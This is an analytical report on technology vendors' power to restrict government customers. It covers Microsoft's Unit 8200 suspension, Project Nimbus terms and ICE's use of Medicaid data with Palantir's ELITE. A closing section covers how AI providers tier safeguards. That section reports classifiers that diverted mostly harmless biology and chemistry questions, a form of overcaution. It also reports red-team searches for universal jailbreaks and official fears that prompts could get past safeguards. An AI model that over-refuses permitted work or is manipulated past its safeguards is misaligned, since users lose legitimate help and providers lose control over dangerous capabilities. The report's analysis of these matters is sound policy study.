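In *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, Yotam Berger (2025), a legal scholar at Stanford, saw the suspension as evidence that technology companies can restrain state surveillance. Berger argued that courts tend to defer to governments on national security and that an intelligence agency under pressure after a disaster is unlikely to restrain itself. The company that supplies the infrastructure may then be the only outsider able to stop a surveillance programme.

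The case shows that a large vendor can enforce its terms against a military customer, even during a war. Davies and Abraham called it the first known case of a US technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began. Before September 2025, a sceptic could reasonably have doubted that Microsoft would enforce the ban on mass surveillance in its terms.

Campaigners thought Microsoft had acted too late and done too little. Hossam Nasr, an organiser with the worker-led group No Azure for Apartheid, called the decision "significant and unprecedented" but objected that it affected only a small set of services for one unit. In April 2026, EFF pointed out that Microsoft had found the misuse only after a public leak. EFF argued that cloud companies should suspend services when there is a credible risk of serious harm, without waiting for definitive proof.

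EFF's standard would have led to earlier action, but it would also give companies more discretion over services that governments use for legitimate work. Berger was uneasy about this discretion, and asked whether Microsoft, if it objects to a surveillance programme itself and not just to hosting it, should also worry about the same officers using Word and Excel. He wanted companies to publish clear policies, and warned that security agencies might otherwise stop relying on private suppliers, especially foreign ones.

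Some Israeli analysts drew that lesson at once. The Israel Democracy Institute's op-ed *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security* described Israel's dependence on technology companies for intelligence archives, battlefield maps, airport face recognition and air raid alerts. If a company's compliance team can disable one of these, it might disable the others. The op-ed treated the power to suspend service as a danger regardless of one's view of surveillance, and urged Israel to build its own capacity or demand "ironclad contractual guarantees".

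Keeping essential services running deserves as much weight as preventing misuse. Hospital platforms and air raid warning systems have to stay on. But a guarantee of uninterrupted service for a warning system will also cover a surveillance archive if both run on the same cloud under the same contract.

### Project Nimbus

Leaked documents suggest that Israel had obtained guarantees that Google and Amazon could not cut it off under their usage policies, four years before the op-ed assumed they could. In 2021 the two companies won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, including its military, for an initial seven years.

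The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) reports that, according to an official overview of the contract, "Adjusted Terms of Service" replaced the companies' standard ones. Israel's finance ministry declined to release the adjusted terms. A related document about third-party software sold through the Nimbus marketplace ruled out restrictions "of any kind", including rules on permitted use.

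In December 2020, before Google won the bid, one of its lawyers warned executives that the company would have to accept a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". The lawyer added that Israel could change the contract unilaterally, and that Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages if Israel breached the rules on permitted uses.

The Guardian and its Israeli partners later obtained finance ministry documents that included a final version of the contract. According to The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, the contract forbids Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service or the companies change their policies. A company that restricted it would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. The only limits listed in a finance ministry analysis are that Israel must not break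 Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. For most purposes, this amounts to an "any lawful use" clause, under which the customer's own parliament decides what is lawful.

The documents also describe a way for Israel to learn about secret foreign court orders. If a court orders a company to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel, the company must send Israel a payment based on the country's dialling code. The company would send 1,000 shekels for an order from the United States (+1) and 3,900 for one from Italy (+39). If identifying the country would reveal too much, the company must pay 100,000 shekels. Israeli officials noted that this arrangement "might collide" with US law.

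Google and Amazon denied that they evade legal orders, but neither answered when asked whether it had ever used the payment code. They said less about the restrictions themselves. Google told reporters in 2024 that Israeli ministries using Nimbus "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy", and linked to the public versions. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, gave employees a similar assurance.

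When The Wire's article appeared, Google referred instead to "the terms of service and acceptable use policy that govern it", which could equally describe the adjusted terms. It declined to discuss which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Amazon said it does not discuss customers without their consent and does not "have visibility into their workloads". Israel's finance ministry would not confirm the details but said "stringent contractual obligations" bound both companies.

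The contract remains confidential, so the evidence comes from leaks, the official overview and unnamed sources. Still, Google has neither published the terms nor said plainly that it may suspend Israel for breaking its standard policy, and either would have settled the matter.

The op-ed was right that a company could still disable its own service, whatever contract terms it had agreed to. But penalties make doing so more expensive, and a company that has given up the right to suspend a customer would have to break its contract to enforce its policy.

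### What suspension needs

A suspension is likely to stop a forbidden use only under four conditions. The vendor has to detect the use and be able to cut it off without stopping everything else. The customer must have no ready substitute. And the vendor must be willing to bear the cost, which includes any penalties in the contract. The cases differ on all four:

| | Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Google and Amazon under Nimbus | Palantir and the NHS |
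|---|---|---|---|
| Can the vendor detect misuse? | It did, after journalists reported it | Amazon says it cannot see workloads | It could easily mistake misuse for ordinary work |
| Can it cut off one use? | It can disable a subscription, but the customer has others | Probably, by account or service | Difficult where many tasks share one platform |
| Does the customer lack a substitute? | No, other clouds were available | No, two suppliers hold the contract | Yes, for now |
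| Can the vendor afford to act? | Yes, at a modest cost | Only by risking lawsuits and heavy penalties | Only by breaching its contract |

Detection has to be early as well as accurate. Microsoft learned what to look for from a newspaper report, which also prompted Unit 8200 to start moving its data. Microsoft could have limited large exports while it investigated, but freezing a customer's data because of a news report would alarm every other customer. An employee who reports a concern in confidence gives the vendor more time, which is a good argument for Microsoft's new reporting channel.

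The second and third conditions often conflict. Disabling one storage account does little harm to anyone else, but the customer can rent storage from another company. A hospital can't quickly replace its platform, so switching it off would have a large effect, mostly on patients. The best candidate for suspension is a specialised feature that few competitors offer and that nobody's safety depends on. Face recognition came closer to this than cloud storage does, because Amazon and Microsoft could withhold face matching from police while still selling them everything else. However, police could still buy it from specialist firms.

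Responsible Statecraft reported that Israeli army units were already buying from Google, Amazon and Microsoft during the war, so substitutes were available long before the dispute. One company's refusal can raise the customer's costs and delay its work, but it can't stop the customer from using the technology unless the other companies refuse too.

Microsoft could afford its decision. In 2023 it expected its partnership with Unit 8200 to earn hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Even $900 million over that period would be $180 million a year, less than 0.1% of its annual revenue of about $282 billion. It was also under pressure from employees and from 60 investors who had asked for a review of its oversight. The same decision would be much harder for a smaller company that sells mainly to governments, which can also retaliate, as the United States did against Anthropic in 2026.

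Microsoft's larger loss may have come earlier, when Google and Amazon beat it to the Nimbus contract, reportedly in part because they were willing to accept Israel's conditions. A customer that fears suspension can require bidders to give up the power to suspend it, so over time such customers will tend to end up with the suppliers least able to restrain them.

A legal rule that applied to every supplier would remove that advantage. In 2022 Israel's justice ministry warned that French and German laws requiring companies to check their supply chains for human rights abuses might lead to orders restricting services to Israel. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has already complained to Ireland's data protection regulator over Microsoft's use of European servers, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*. European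 regulators would have less reach over Nimbus, because Google and Amazon agreed to build data centres in Israel, partly to keep government data away from foreign regulation.

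## Cases where data or tools were put to new uses

Unit 8200 itself made the recordings it stored on Azure. Data can also be put to a new use when the organization that collected them gives them to another. The best documented recent example involves American health records, ICE and Palantir.

### How ICE got Medicaid records

Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The states run it, and a federal agency, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), holds data on everyone enrolled. CMS long told patients on its website that it used their personal information only to run its health programmes. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also had a published policy, in place since at least 2013, against using those data for immigration enforcement.

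The agencies had written both policies themselves and could rewrite them. In June 2025 CMS began sending ICE data about Medicaid patients, and on 9 July the two signed an agreement. It gave ICE direct access to databases covering more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. The Copper Courier reported that ICE could view the data daily, that the data included home addresses and Social Security numbers, and that the government had not announced the agreement. The Associated Press revealed the agreement. *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data* (Bove, 2026) reported that the documents became public in January 2026, after 404 Media and the Freedom of the Press Foundation sued for them.

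A group of states led by California had already sued on 1 July over the first transfers. Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) on 12 August. He found that ICE mainly wanted current addresses for people in the country unlawfully, but that CMS appeared to have given it "unfettered access" to all information about every patient, including citizens. He barred ICE from using the suing states' data for immigration enforcement while the case continued.

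Chhabria based his decision on the narrow ground that the two agencies apparently hadn't thought through and explained their change of policy, as the Administrative Procedure Act requires. Medicaid officials had told the court that frightened patients were leaving the programme and avoiding care. Although these officials were the states' own witnesses, Chhabria accepted that the data sharing threatened to disrupt Medicaid and that neither agency seemed to have considered this.

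He saw nothing "categorically unlawful" in the sharing itself. In a footnote, he also doubted that CMS could have kept its old policy if the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, had objected. CMS may therefore never have had the power to keep a promise that patients had relied on for years.

### Five permitted fields

The agencies later wrote down their reasons, and the US Department of Justice (2025) told the court on 21 November that they had finished. ICE argued that people in the country unlawfully must generally give the government their addresses anyway, so those people's reliance on the old policy deserved "little to no weight".

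On 29 December, Chhabria accepted most of this in the second *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Federal immigration law requires every government department to hand over, on request, what its records show about the identity and location of non-citizens. "Congress could not have made a clearer statement," he wrote. He found that each of the health privacy laws the states cited either allowed disclosure in these circumstances or did not cover the data ICE had requested.

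He still would not approve the vaguer parts of the new policies, which might have let ICE obtain medical details or records about citizens. Until the case ended or the agencies explained themselves better, the health department could share the suing states' data only if they met three conditions:

- they came from Medicaid;
- they concerned only people who were not lawfully residing in the United States;
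- they revealed only those people's citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid ID.

If the department could not separate the permitted data from the rest, it could not share any of the data. ICE could not use data it already had unless those data met the same conditions. The order protected only people in the 22 states that had sued.

A database can apply the first and third conditions easily, because they concern where a record came from and which columns it has. The second condition depends on knowing who is in the country lawfully, which a health insurer has little reason to track precisely. Bove cited a warning from KFF, a health policy research organisation, that if CMS's data were like the data available to researchers, nobody could pick out the people without lawful status.

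### The file of 7 January

Nine days after the order, CMS sent ICE a file on millions of people, including many living in the country legally. According to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*, another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. Federal officials later admitted that both files exceeded what the court allowed.

The suing states spent more than two months trying to find out what had happened. Their correspondence with the government's lawyers appears in the State of California's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), which argues the states' case but quotes the government's replies at length.

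On 6 February a government lawyer wrote that a green card or visa was "not completely determinative" of whether someone was legally present, because even a permanent resident can lose that status after a crime. Two weeks later the government said ICE was "still trying to wrap its arms around" the unclear cases in a "large and complex data set". It also said ICE had not loaded the data into any system its officers used, and repeated this on 13 March.

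By then ICE was proposing to search the file for people with final removal orders, whom the court's order clearly did not protect, and load only their details into its enforcement databases. This filter would have limited what officers saw, but it would have run at ICE, after the agency had received everyone else's data.

Shortly before the states filed their motion on 26 March, the government offered to delete the data. It also explained that CMS had sent records of people whom its database listed as non-citizens. Green card holders, refugees and people with valid visas are all non-citizens, so a file selected that way could not have met the court's second condition. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the government's earlier statement that ICE had based its requests on the removal cases it was pursuing.

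"Error" describes only part of what went wrong. CMS used a crude rule to select the records, but the government's lawyers were also defending a reading of "lawfully" that would have left many legal immigrants unprotected.

At a hearing on 30 April, Chhabria warned that if the government "cannot be sufficiently careful then it can't use the information". The government agreed that day to temporarily stop using the 22 states' data, as Adlin (2026) reported in *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*. In late May, after officials had admitted the improper transfers, Chhabria ordered a pause in the sharing.

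In July the Justice Department told the court that CMS had accidentally sent the file to ICE again while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE staff deleted it and said nobody had used it for law enforcement. A day later a wider search found that half a dozen users still had copies of the original January file. Alberto Briseno, an ICE section chief, told the court that the searches had shown how hard it was to be sure of finding "every possible variation of the file".

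### From ICE to Palantir

On 16 July the states disclosed that ICE had also passed the January data to Palantir. The states had asked the government how it knew that its contractors had deleted the data. The government replied that someone had shared the data in a Microsoft Teams chat and that they were no longer there. It produced a redacted transcript in which ICE staff appear to ask Palantir to delete the file. Palantir told NPR that it had purged the dataset "pursuant to government instruction", and that its employees use customers' data only to help integrate and analyse them.

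Palantir probably deleted the file, since it had little to gain from keeping it and would have faced a scandal if a copy had surfaced. But the public evidence is the company's word and a transcript of a request. Removing a file from a chat does not remove copies that people have downloaded, as ICE had just discovered on its own computers.

The Teams chat also bypassed the safeguards that Palantir describes to its critics. In a March letter to EFF, Palantir (2026) wrote that each customer's copy of its software is "legally, technically, and operationally distinct", and that an "indelible audit log" records everything on the platform "from data ingest onwards". Even if both statements are true, neither safeguard affected this transfer. CMS gave the data to ICE directly, so no data had to move between customers' copies of Palantir's software. A file in a Teams chat has not yet reached the platform,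 so it has no marking or log entry there.

Palantir deleted the data when its customer told it to, as a processor should. A vendor that waits for an instruction will delete improper data only after the customer or a court has noticed it.

The dispute over who counts as lawfully present continued into September. The Justice Department had asked Chhabria to let ICE receive data on a broader group, potentially everyone without permanent status. On 3 September he ruled that ICE could not have the data of people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He was also sceptical about giving it data on people with Temporary Protected Status, which the government grants to people from countries in crisis, and people with DACA, which defers deportation for those who arrived as children. "They are here lawfully," he said, but he did not settle the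 point. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reported that he told the two sides to agree on the proper scope of his order.

### What is known about ELITE

The transfer to Palantir drew attention because Palantir supplies ICE with ELITE, the tool that maps people who may be deportable and scores how likely each is to live at a given address. The evidence doesn't establish that the January file went into ELITE.

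In its 2025 inventory of AI systems, the US Department of Homeland Security lists Palantir as the vendor of Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting (ELITE) and gives the tool's start date as 7 June 2025. Language models in ELITE extract addresses from criminal records and warrants, and officers decide which leads to follow. The department concluded that the tool was not "high-impact" because its AI only extracts addresses and people make the decisions. The entry does not mention Medicaid. It lists the system as "Palantir Federal Cloud Service", which suggests that Palantir hosts it. FedScoop noted that Palantir had never appeared in the department's inventory before.

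The evidence of a link to health data comes from leaks. In January 2026, 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* reported, based on internal ICE material, that the tool receives addresses from the health department and other sources. 404 Media later published a version of the manual in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*.

Palantir's letter to EFF partly supports this. The company wrote that ELITE lets ICE bring in "limited data shared by other departments" under an agreement that permits use of that data for immigration enforcement. Palantir said the tool finds the likely addresses of "specific individuals", such as people with final removal orders or serious criminal charges, and is not for finding places where many potential detainees live.

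EFF disputes that description. It cites sworn testimony that agents in Oregon used ELITE to decide where to carry out sweeps, and an instruction in the leaked guide for operators to turn off filters to "display all targets within a Special Operations dataset". According to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, Mustafa Kasubhai, a federal judge who heard evidence about the same operations, wrote in February 2026 that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns where they believed farm workers lived. He found that ICE had probably made unlawful arrests without warrants.

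| Claim | Best public evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| CMS sent ICE data that the court had not allowed | The government's admissions in court | Established |
| ICE passed the January data to Palantir | Documents from the lawsuit, and Palantir's statement that it purged them | Established |
| Officers used ELITE in Oregon | Sworn testimony, described in a judge's opinion | Established |
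| ELITE receives addresses from the health department | Leaked ICE material; Palantir's reference to other departments' data | Likely |
| Some of those addresses come from Medicaid | EFF's and journalists' accounts; the 2025 agreement, which made it possible | Plausible, but no official confirmation |
| The January file went into ELITE | None. The government told the states in March that the data had stayed out of enforcement databases | Not shown |

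Palantir and EFF may both be describing the same screen accurately. A map that shows the addresses of specific people also shows where those people live close together, so an officer can use it to find a person or to find a cluster. The testimony suggests that officers in Oregon used ELITE more broadly than Palantir's account implies. Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, has sued ICE for its records on the tool, according to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*, and those records may provide more evidence.

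Most of the repurposing was lawful, despite the breach involving the disputed January file. The court's order does not cover 28 states, and in the other 22 it was written to let ICE have the addresses of people with no lawful status. ELITE could therefore contain a great many Medicaid addresses without anyone having broken the order.

The tool has changed along with the data. Palantir says its earlier work for ICE included support for investigations into smuggling and drug trafficking. ELITE came under a separate pilot contract, which Palantir says it and ICE began negotiating under President Biden. ICE could buy this deportation tool from a company that already knew its systems, but it was not simply using an old product on new targets.

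### Earlier cases

Governments put personal data to new uses long before they had platforms to combine it. Before the 1940 US census, President Franklin Roosevelt assured people that nobody would disclose their individual answers, and the law protected those answers. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans in small areas, in some cities block by block. The army used the counts to plan the removal and internment of about 120,000 people, most of them US citizens.

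Those block counts named nobody, so releasing them arguably did not break the promise. In March 1942 Congress removed the promise with a war powers act that let the Bureau give individual records to other agencies. For decades the Bureau maintained that it had released no names. In 2007 the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer published evidence that in 1943 it had given the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The block counts did far more harm than that list, so offers to share "only totals" call for caution.

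The European Union openly changed the purpose of Eurodac, its database of asylum seekers' fingerprints. Eurodac opened in 2003 so that governments could work out which country should handle an asylum claim. In 2013 EU legislators voted to let police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, search it from 2015 for suspects in terrorism and other serious crimes. Police had to try other databases first and show reasonable grounds for each search. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, objected that nobody had demonstrated a need. A 2024 law added facial images and lowered the minimum age for collecting data from 14 to six. Asylum seekers must give their fingerprints, so they cannot opt out of these uses.

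In March 2020, Singapore's government introduced TraceTogether, an app that recorded which phones had been near each other. A minister said the data would be used only to trace people exposed to Covid-19. In January 2021, when nearly 80% of residents were using the app or a matching token, another minister told parliament that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Singapore's criminal procedure code already let police demand any data they needed when the app was introduced, but the minister who gave the assurance said he had not thought of the code at the time. Police had used this power once to get TraceTogether data, in a murder case. After a public outcry, parliament passed a law in February 2021 that restricted police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime.

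The British example is closest to Medact's fears about the NHS platform. For years the Home Office asked NHS Digital, which then held national patient data, for the addresses of people the Home Office had lost track of, making more than 8,000 requests in the first eleven months of 2016. The two bodies published a memorandum on the arrangement in January 2017, and doctors, campaigners and MPs attacked it. The House of Commons health committee called for the sharing to stop, while NHS Digital's leaders defended it as lawful. In May 2018 the government restricted the sharing to people facing deportation for serious crimes, and NHS Digital withdrew from the memorandum later that year.

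Officials did all this without a data platform, which supports the view that the platform isn't the underlying cause of the problem. But the Home Office made roughly 740 requests a month about individuals, while CMS sent ICE a single file of data on millions of people.

### Two limits in Germany

Police in the German state of Hesse have used a version of Palantir's Gotham since 2017 to search across previously separate databases. State law allowed this for preventing serious crimes. Hamburg had a similar law but was not using such a system. On 16 February 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled both laws unconstitutional.

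German constitutional law already limited how police could reuse data collected for another purpose. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that automated analysis is a further intrusion, even when the police lawfully hold every record, because combining records can produce knowledge that no single record contained. For example, a search might build a profile of somebody who appears in the files only as a witness or a victim. The court therefore set a higher legal threshold for more powerful tools. Before police can analyse many kinds of data with open-ended methods, there must be a sufficiently specific danger to something as important as a person's life or liberty. A lower threshold can be enough if a law restricts the data and the methods.

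The court struck down Hamburg's law at once and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to improve its own, with restrictions in the meantime. Hesse did so, and its police kept Palantir's software, which the court had not banned. The Society for Civil Rights, the group behind the original complaint, has since challenged the new law.

Palantir supplies both the Hesse police and ICE, and both use its software to combine records and find people, but they work under different legal limits. In Hesse, a court applying the German constitution set limits that depend on what the software can do. Judge Chhabria could only consider whether the American agencies had followed their statutes and explained their decisions, so his order depends on which data ICE receives, not on what ELITE does with them.

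Germany's truck toll system uses cameras over the motorways and units inside the vehicles to record where trucks go, information that would interest the police. In 2003 a local court ordered the toll operator to hand over data in a theft case. Parliament responded the next year by tightening the law. The operator may use the data only for tolls, and nobody may transfer, use or seize them under any other law.

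That rule stayed in place despite repeated requests from interior ministers and police chiefs to change it, but it slowed one serious investigation. Between 2008 and 2013, a truck driver fired hundreds of shots at other vehicles on German motorways. Investigators could not use the toll cameras, so the federal police set up their own number plate readers along the routes and eventually caught him. The delay left people at risk for longer. But the rule also meant that the police had to justify a separate operation for a single investigation and could not simply search records of every truck in the country.

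### The cases side by side

| Case | Original limit | Who changed or breached it | By what route | How it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid, 2025 | Health programmes only | CMS and ICE | Agreement, under existing law | Press reports | A judge allowed five fields about some people |
| Medicaid, 2026 | The judge's three conditions | CMS; ICE then passed the data on | Error, plus a dispute over "lawfully" | Questions from the states, then court filings | A pause, deletions and more litigation |
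| US census, 1940s | No release of individual answers | Congress and the Census Bureau | Law for the names; the block counts needed no change | Historians' research | An official apology in 2000; Congress's exemption lapsed in 1947 |
| Eurodac | Asylum claims | EU legislators | Law | Public legislation | Police searches from 2015, and wider collection under the 2024 law |
| TraceTogether | Contact tracing | Singapore's police | Existing law, which overrode a promise | An answer in parliament | A law limiting police use to seven categories of crime |
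| NHS Digital | Care and running the health service | NHS Digital and the Home Office | Agreement | A published memorandum and an inquiry by MPs | Restriction to serious crime in 2018 |
| Hesse and Hamburg | Limits on reusing police data | State parliaments | Law | Public legislation and a constitutional complaint | The court rejected both laws |
| German truck tolls | Toll collection | A local court | Court order | A published ruling | Parliament closed the gap, and the limit held |

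The cases in this table can show how data reach a new use but not how often this happens, so their number isn't evidence that limits usually fail. Each case is here because a journalist, court, parliament or historian made it public. The Flock Safety searches, for example, became known when outsiders obtained the logs. The table omits breaches that were never made public, as well as occasions when an official asked for data, was refused and gave up, which rarely make news.

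### Which safeguard would have mattered

Better engineering could have prevented the January transfer. ICE could have sent CMS a list of people with final removal orders, and CMS could have returned addresses for the people it found. ICE would have learned nothing about anyone else. The five fields the order permits suggest this design, because they don't include names, which ICE would not need if it already knew whom it was asking about. ICE might dislike revealing to CMS whom it was looking for, but cryptographic methods exist for comparing two lists without revealing either in full. Similar names would still cause some mistakes, but far fewer.

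The later copies called for ordinary access controls. If ICE had kept the file in one controlled location, blocked downloads and logged every access, Briseno would have had one place to search. Palantir's platform could have provided these controls, but ICE would have had to load the file into it before the agency's lawyers had decided whether ICE could lawfully keep the data.

These measures would not have affected the 2025 agreement, because both agencies wanted the data shared. A duty to announce the change in advance would have helped. The requirement to give reasons delayed the sharing for more than four months and led to narrower terms. NHS Digital lacked the safeguard of independent approval for each request. A judge might well have refused to release a patient's address over a suspected visa offence. Publicity was the main restraint instead, but it took effect only after years of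 sharing.

Singapore's TraceTogether app had good technical protection, keeping most data on the user's own phone and deleting them after 25 days. But the minister's assurance about the data did not account for a general police power that already existed, and that power overrode it. CMS's policy had the same flaw, because the immigration statute covers "any information in any records" of any department. The toll law works because its drafters looked for such powers and ruled them out. A hospital that wants to know whether its own promise would hold could start the same way, by listing every law under which somebody could demand the data.

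The legal challenges in Hesse and Hamburg depended on an outsider with the right to sue and a constitution that state parliaments could not amend. Patients do not have that right under the NHS's contract with Palantir. The EU's legislators faced a weaker check over Eurodac because their own watchdog could only advise them. If Eurodac had kept fingerprints only until a country accepted responsibility for an asylum claim, the police would have had far fewer to search.

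No access rule or contract would have stopped Congress in 1942. The Census Bureau could have protected Japanese Americans only by not asking about ancestry, or by never tabulating it for areas as small as a city block. But without those figures, a government would find it harder to see which groups are poor, badly housed or short of schools.

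## How AI model providers apply different rules to different customers

Medicaid's databases had no information about how ICE would use the addresses they returned. A language model processes the text of a request, so it can refuse if the text reveals a prohibited purpose. Providers also run most of their models on servers they control, where they can add different checks for different customers.

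### The path of one request

Suppose a security engineer at a hospital finds a flaw in the login page of the website where patients read their test results. To prove that an attacker could use the flaw, the engineer asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. The hospital's software sends the request through an API, the interface other programs use to call the model. A thief who wanted the test results could send an identically worded request.

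| Step | What happens to the request | How the rule can differ between customers |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | A digital key identifies the hospital's account and often a project within it | The provider decides which models and exceptions each account gets |
| Customer's instructions | The hospital's software adds its own text, such as "the user tests our systems" | Each customer writes its own |
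| Classifiers | Separate models score the request or the answer, and can block it or send it to a weaker model | The provider can relax them for approved accounts |
| Trained refusals | The model may decline to help | Mostly by offering a different model |
| Logging | The provider or the customer stores the request and the answer, or nobody does | It depends on the model and the contract |
| Later review | Software looks for patterns across many requests, and a person may check what it flags | It depends on who kept the data |
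| Action against the account | The provider warns the customer, slows the service, suspends it or closes the account | The provider decides, unless a contract limits it |

A model may be more willing to answer if a hospital says in its instructions that it is testing "our systems", but a thief can write the same sentence. Providers therefore check who a customer is before unlocking their models' most dangerous capabilities.

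A provider can change classifiers far more easily than trained refusals, though the two may look alike to the engineer. OpenAI's support pages distinguish system-level messages, which block, slow or reroute a request, from refusals in which the model responds but declines to help. An account owner can switch on approved access for one project, and the change takes effect within about 15 minutes. Trained refusals are part of the model. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of War, records that Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it.

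### A universal policy with exceptions

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is much more specific about uses than the NHS's contract with Palantir. It forbids customers to use Claude to design weapons, to track people's movements or communications without their consent, or to suggest whom the police should investigate or arrest. It allows other uses on conditions. An insurer that uses Claude to refuse a treatment must have a qualified person review the decision and tell the patient that AI was involved. The insurer does not need a review before approving treatment that a clinician has ordered.

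Anthropic calls its list of outright bans "Universal Usage Standards", but it makes exceptions for some governments. It may tailor restrictions to an agency's mission and legal powers if it judges those restrictions and the safeguards adequate. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* described early exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as detecting human trafficking or sabotage campaigns.

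A provider can easily tailor a policy to a single customer because it changes a document, not the product. But the policy restrains that customer only to the extent that the provider can detect or block breaches. Anthropic cannot view prompts on the US military's systems, and the court called its policy there "a purely contractual limit".

### One model under two names

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same model as two products. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that anyone could use Fable 5, which came with classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). If a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it, and the user received a notice. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability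 to complete the high-risk requests.

Anthropic offered Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that defend networks or run important infrastructure. It also planned to give selected biologists the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cybersecurity ones still on. A provider can therefore relax its rules on one subject for one group of customers without training another model.

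Anthropic had set the classifiers to be cautious, so they also affected people with harmless questions. They intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions overall but diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic later narrowed them. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, the biology safeguards now trigger 85% less often on basic biology and medical questions, and programmers see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Fable 5.1 is also allowed to look for flaws in software, but requests to write exploits still go to an Opus model.

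The hospital's engineer could therefore use Fable to find the flaw in the login page, but a weaker model would help prove that the flaw matters. With the newest version, that help depends on the hospital's settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that most Claude apps switch to the older model automatically, while API customers have to set up the switch themselves.

The arrangement works only if the classifiers are hard to trick. Fable and Mythos share a model, so a successful jailbreak of Fable could give the public much of what Anthropic had reserved for vetted customers. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Later that month, the US government told Anthropic to shut the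 model off. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, a Wall Street Journal reporter said officials feared users could get around Fable's safeguards with the right prompts. Anthropic suspended Fable and Mythos, and later restored them.

Some rules depend only on when a customer signed up. To make distillation harder, Anthropic stopped API accounts created after the launch of Fable 5.1 from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's reasoning. Existing accounts could still do so, although Anthropic plans to apply the rule to everyone in future models. The exception avoided disrupting established customers, but it also let any distiller who already had an account keep making these edits.

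### Vetted access for security work

OpenAI began a similar system with an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* called it an "identity and trust-based framework" for giving defenders stronger capabilities. The current version is called Daybreak. Anthropic's equivalent has had three tiers since October 2026, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out. OpenAI's help page on Daybreak describes a similar division:

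| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work, such as analysing malware | Defense Access, for individuals and organisations | Daybreak Blue, for individuals and organisations |
| Authorised attacks to test a system | Red Team Access, for up to 75 people in an approved organisation | Daybreak Red, for approved organisations |
| The most restricted access | Specialized Access, for up to 25 people who test systems such as power grids; the US government helps review applications | GPT-6 Cyber, a separate model that needs its own approval |
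| How a customer switches it on | By workspace, staff role or linked cloud account | By project or user, and usually again for each request |
| Use in products for other people | With separate approval, but not yet if outsiders can prompt the model | Not allowed under Daybreak; a separate partner programme exists |

OpenAI does not automatically give a customer it trusts with one model the same freedom on a more capable one. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but customers need Daybreak Red for the same treatment on GPT-6.2 Sol. This is a sensible way to handle a general product whose risks grow with each release.

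OpenAI also leaves the relaxed safeguards off by default. An engineer using the API has to name the access programme in the request, and without it, a request to one of the newer models gets the standard safeguards. The design resembles the database in which every query must include a stated purpose. The requirement prevents accidents, such as an ordinary chatbot running with a security team's permissions, but it cannot stop an approved engineer from naming the programme while attacking someone else's system.

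Anthropic and OpenAI both ask for evidence before they approve anyone. For Red Team Access, a hospital's own testers would need to give Anthropic proof of the hospital's security programme, name the team's leader, and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. They would also need professional certificates, published research or a redacted report of an earlier test. Individuals must show identity documents, and OpenAI also requires them to own a physical security key.

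This evidence is good for excluding impostors but much less useful for predicting what an approved person will do later. Vetting can fail even at excluding impostors. A technical fault in OpenAI's verification process forced the company to remove access from some individual accounts and ask their owners to reapply.

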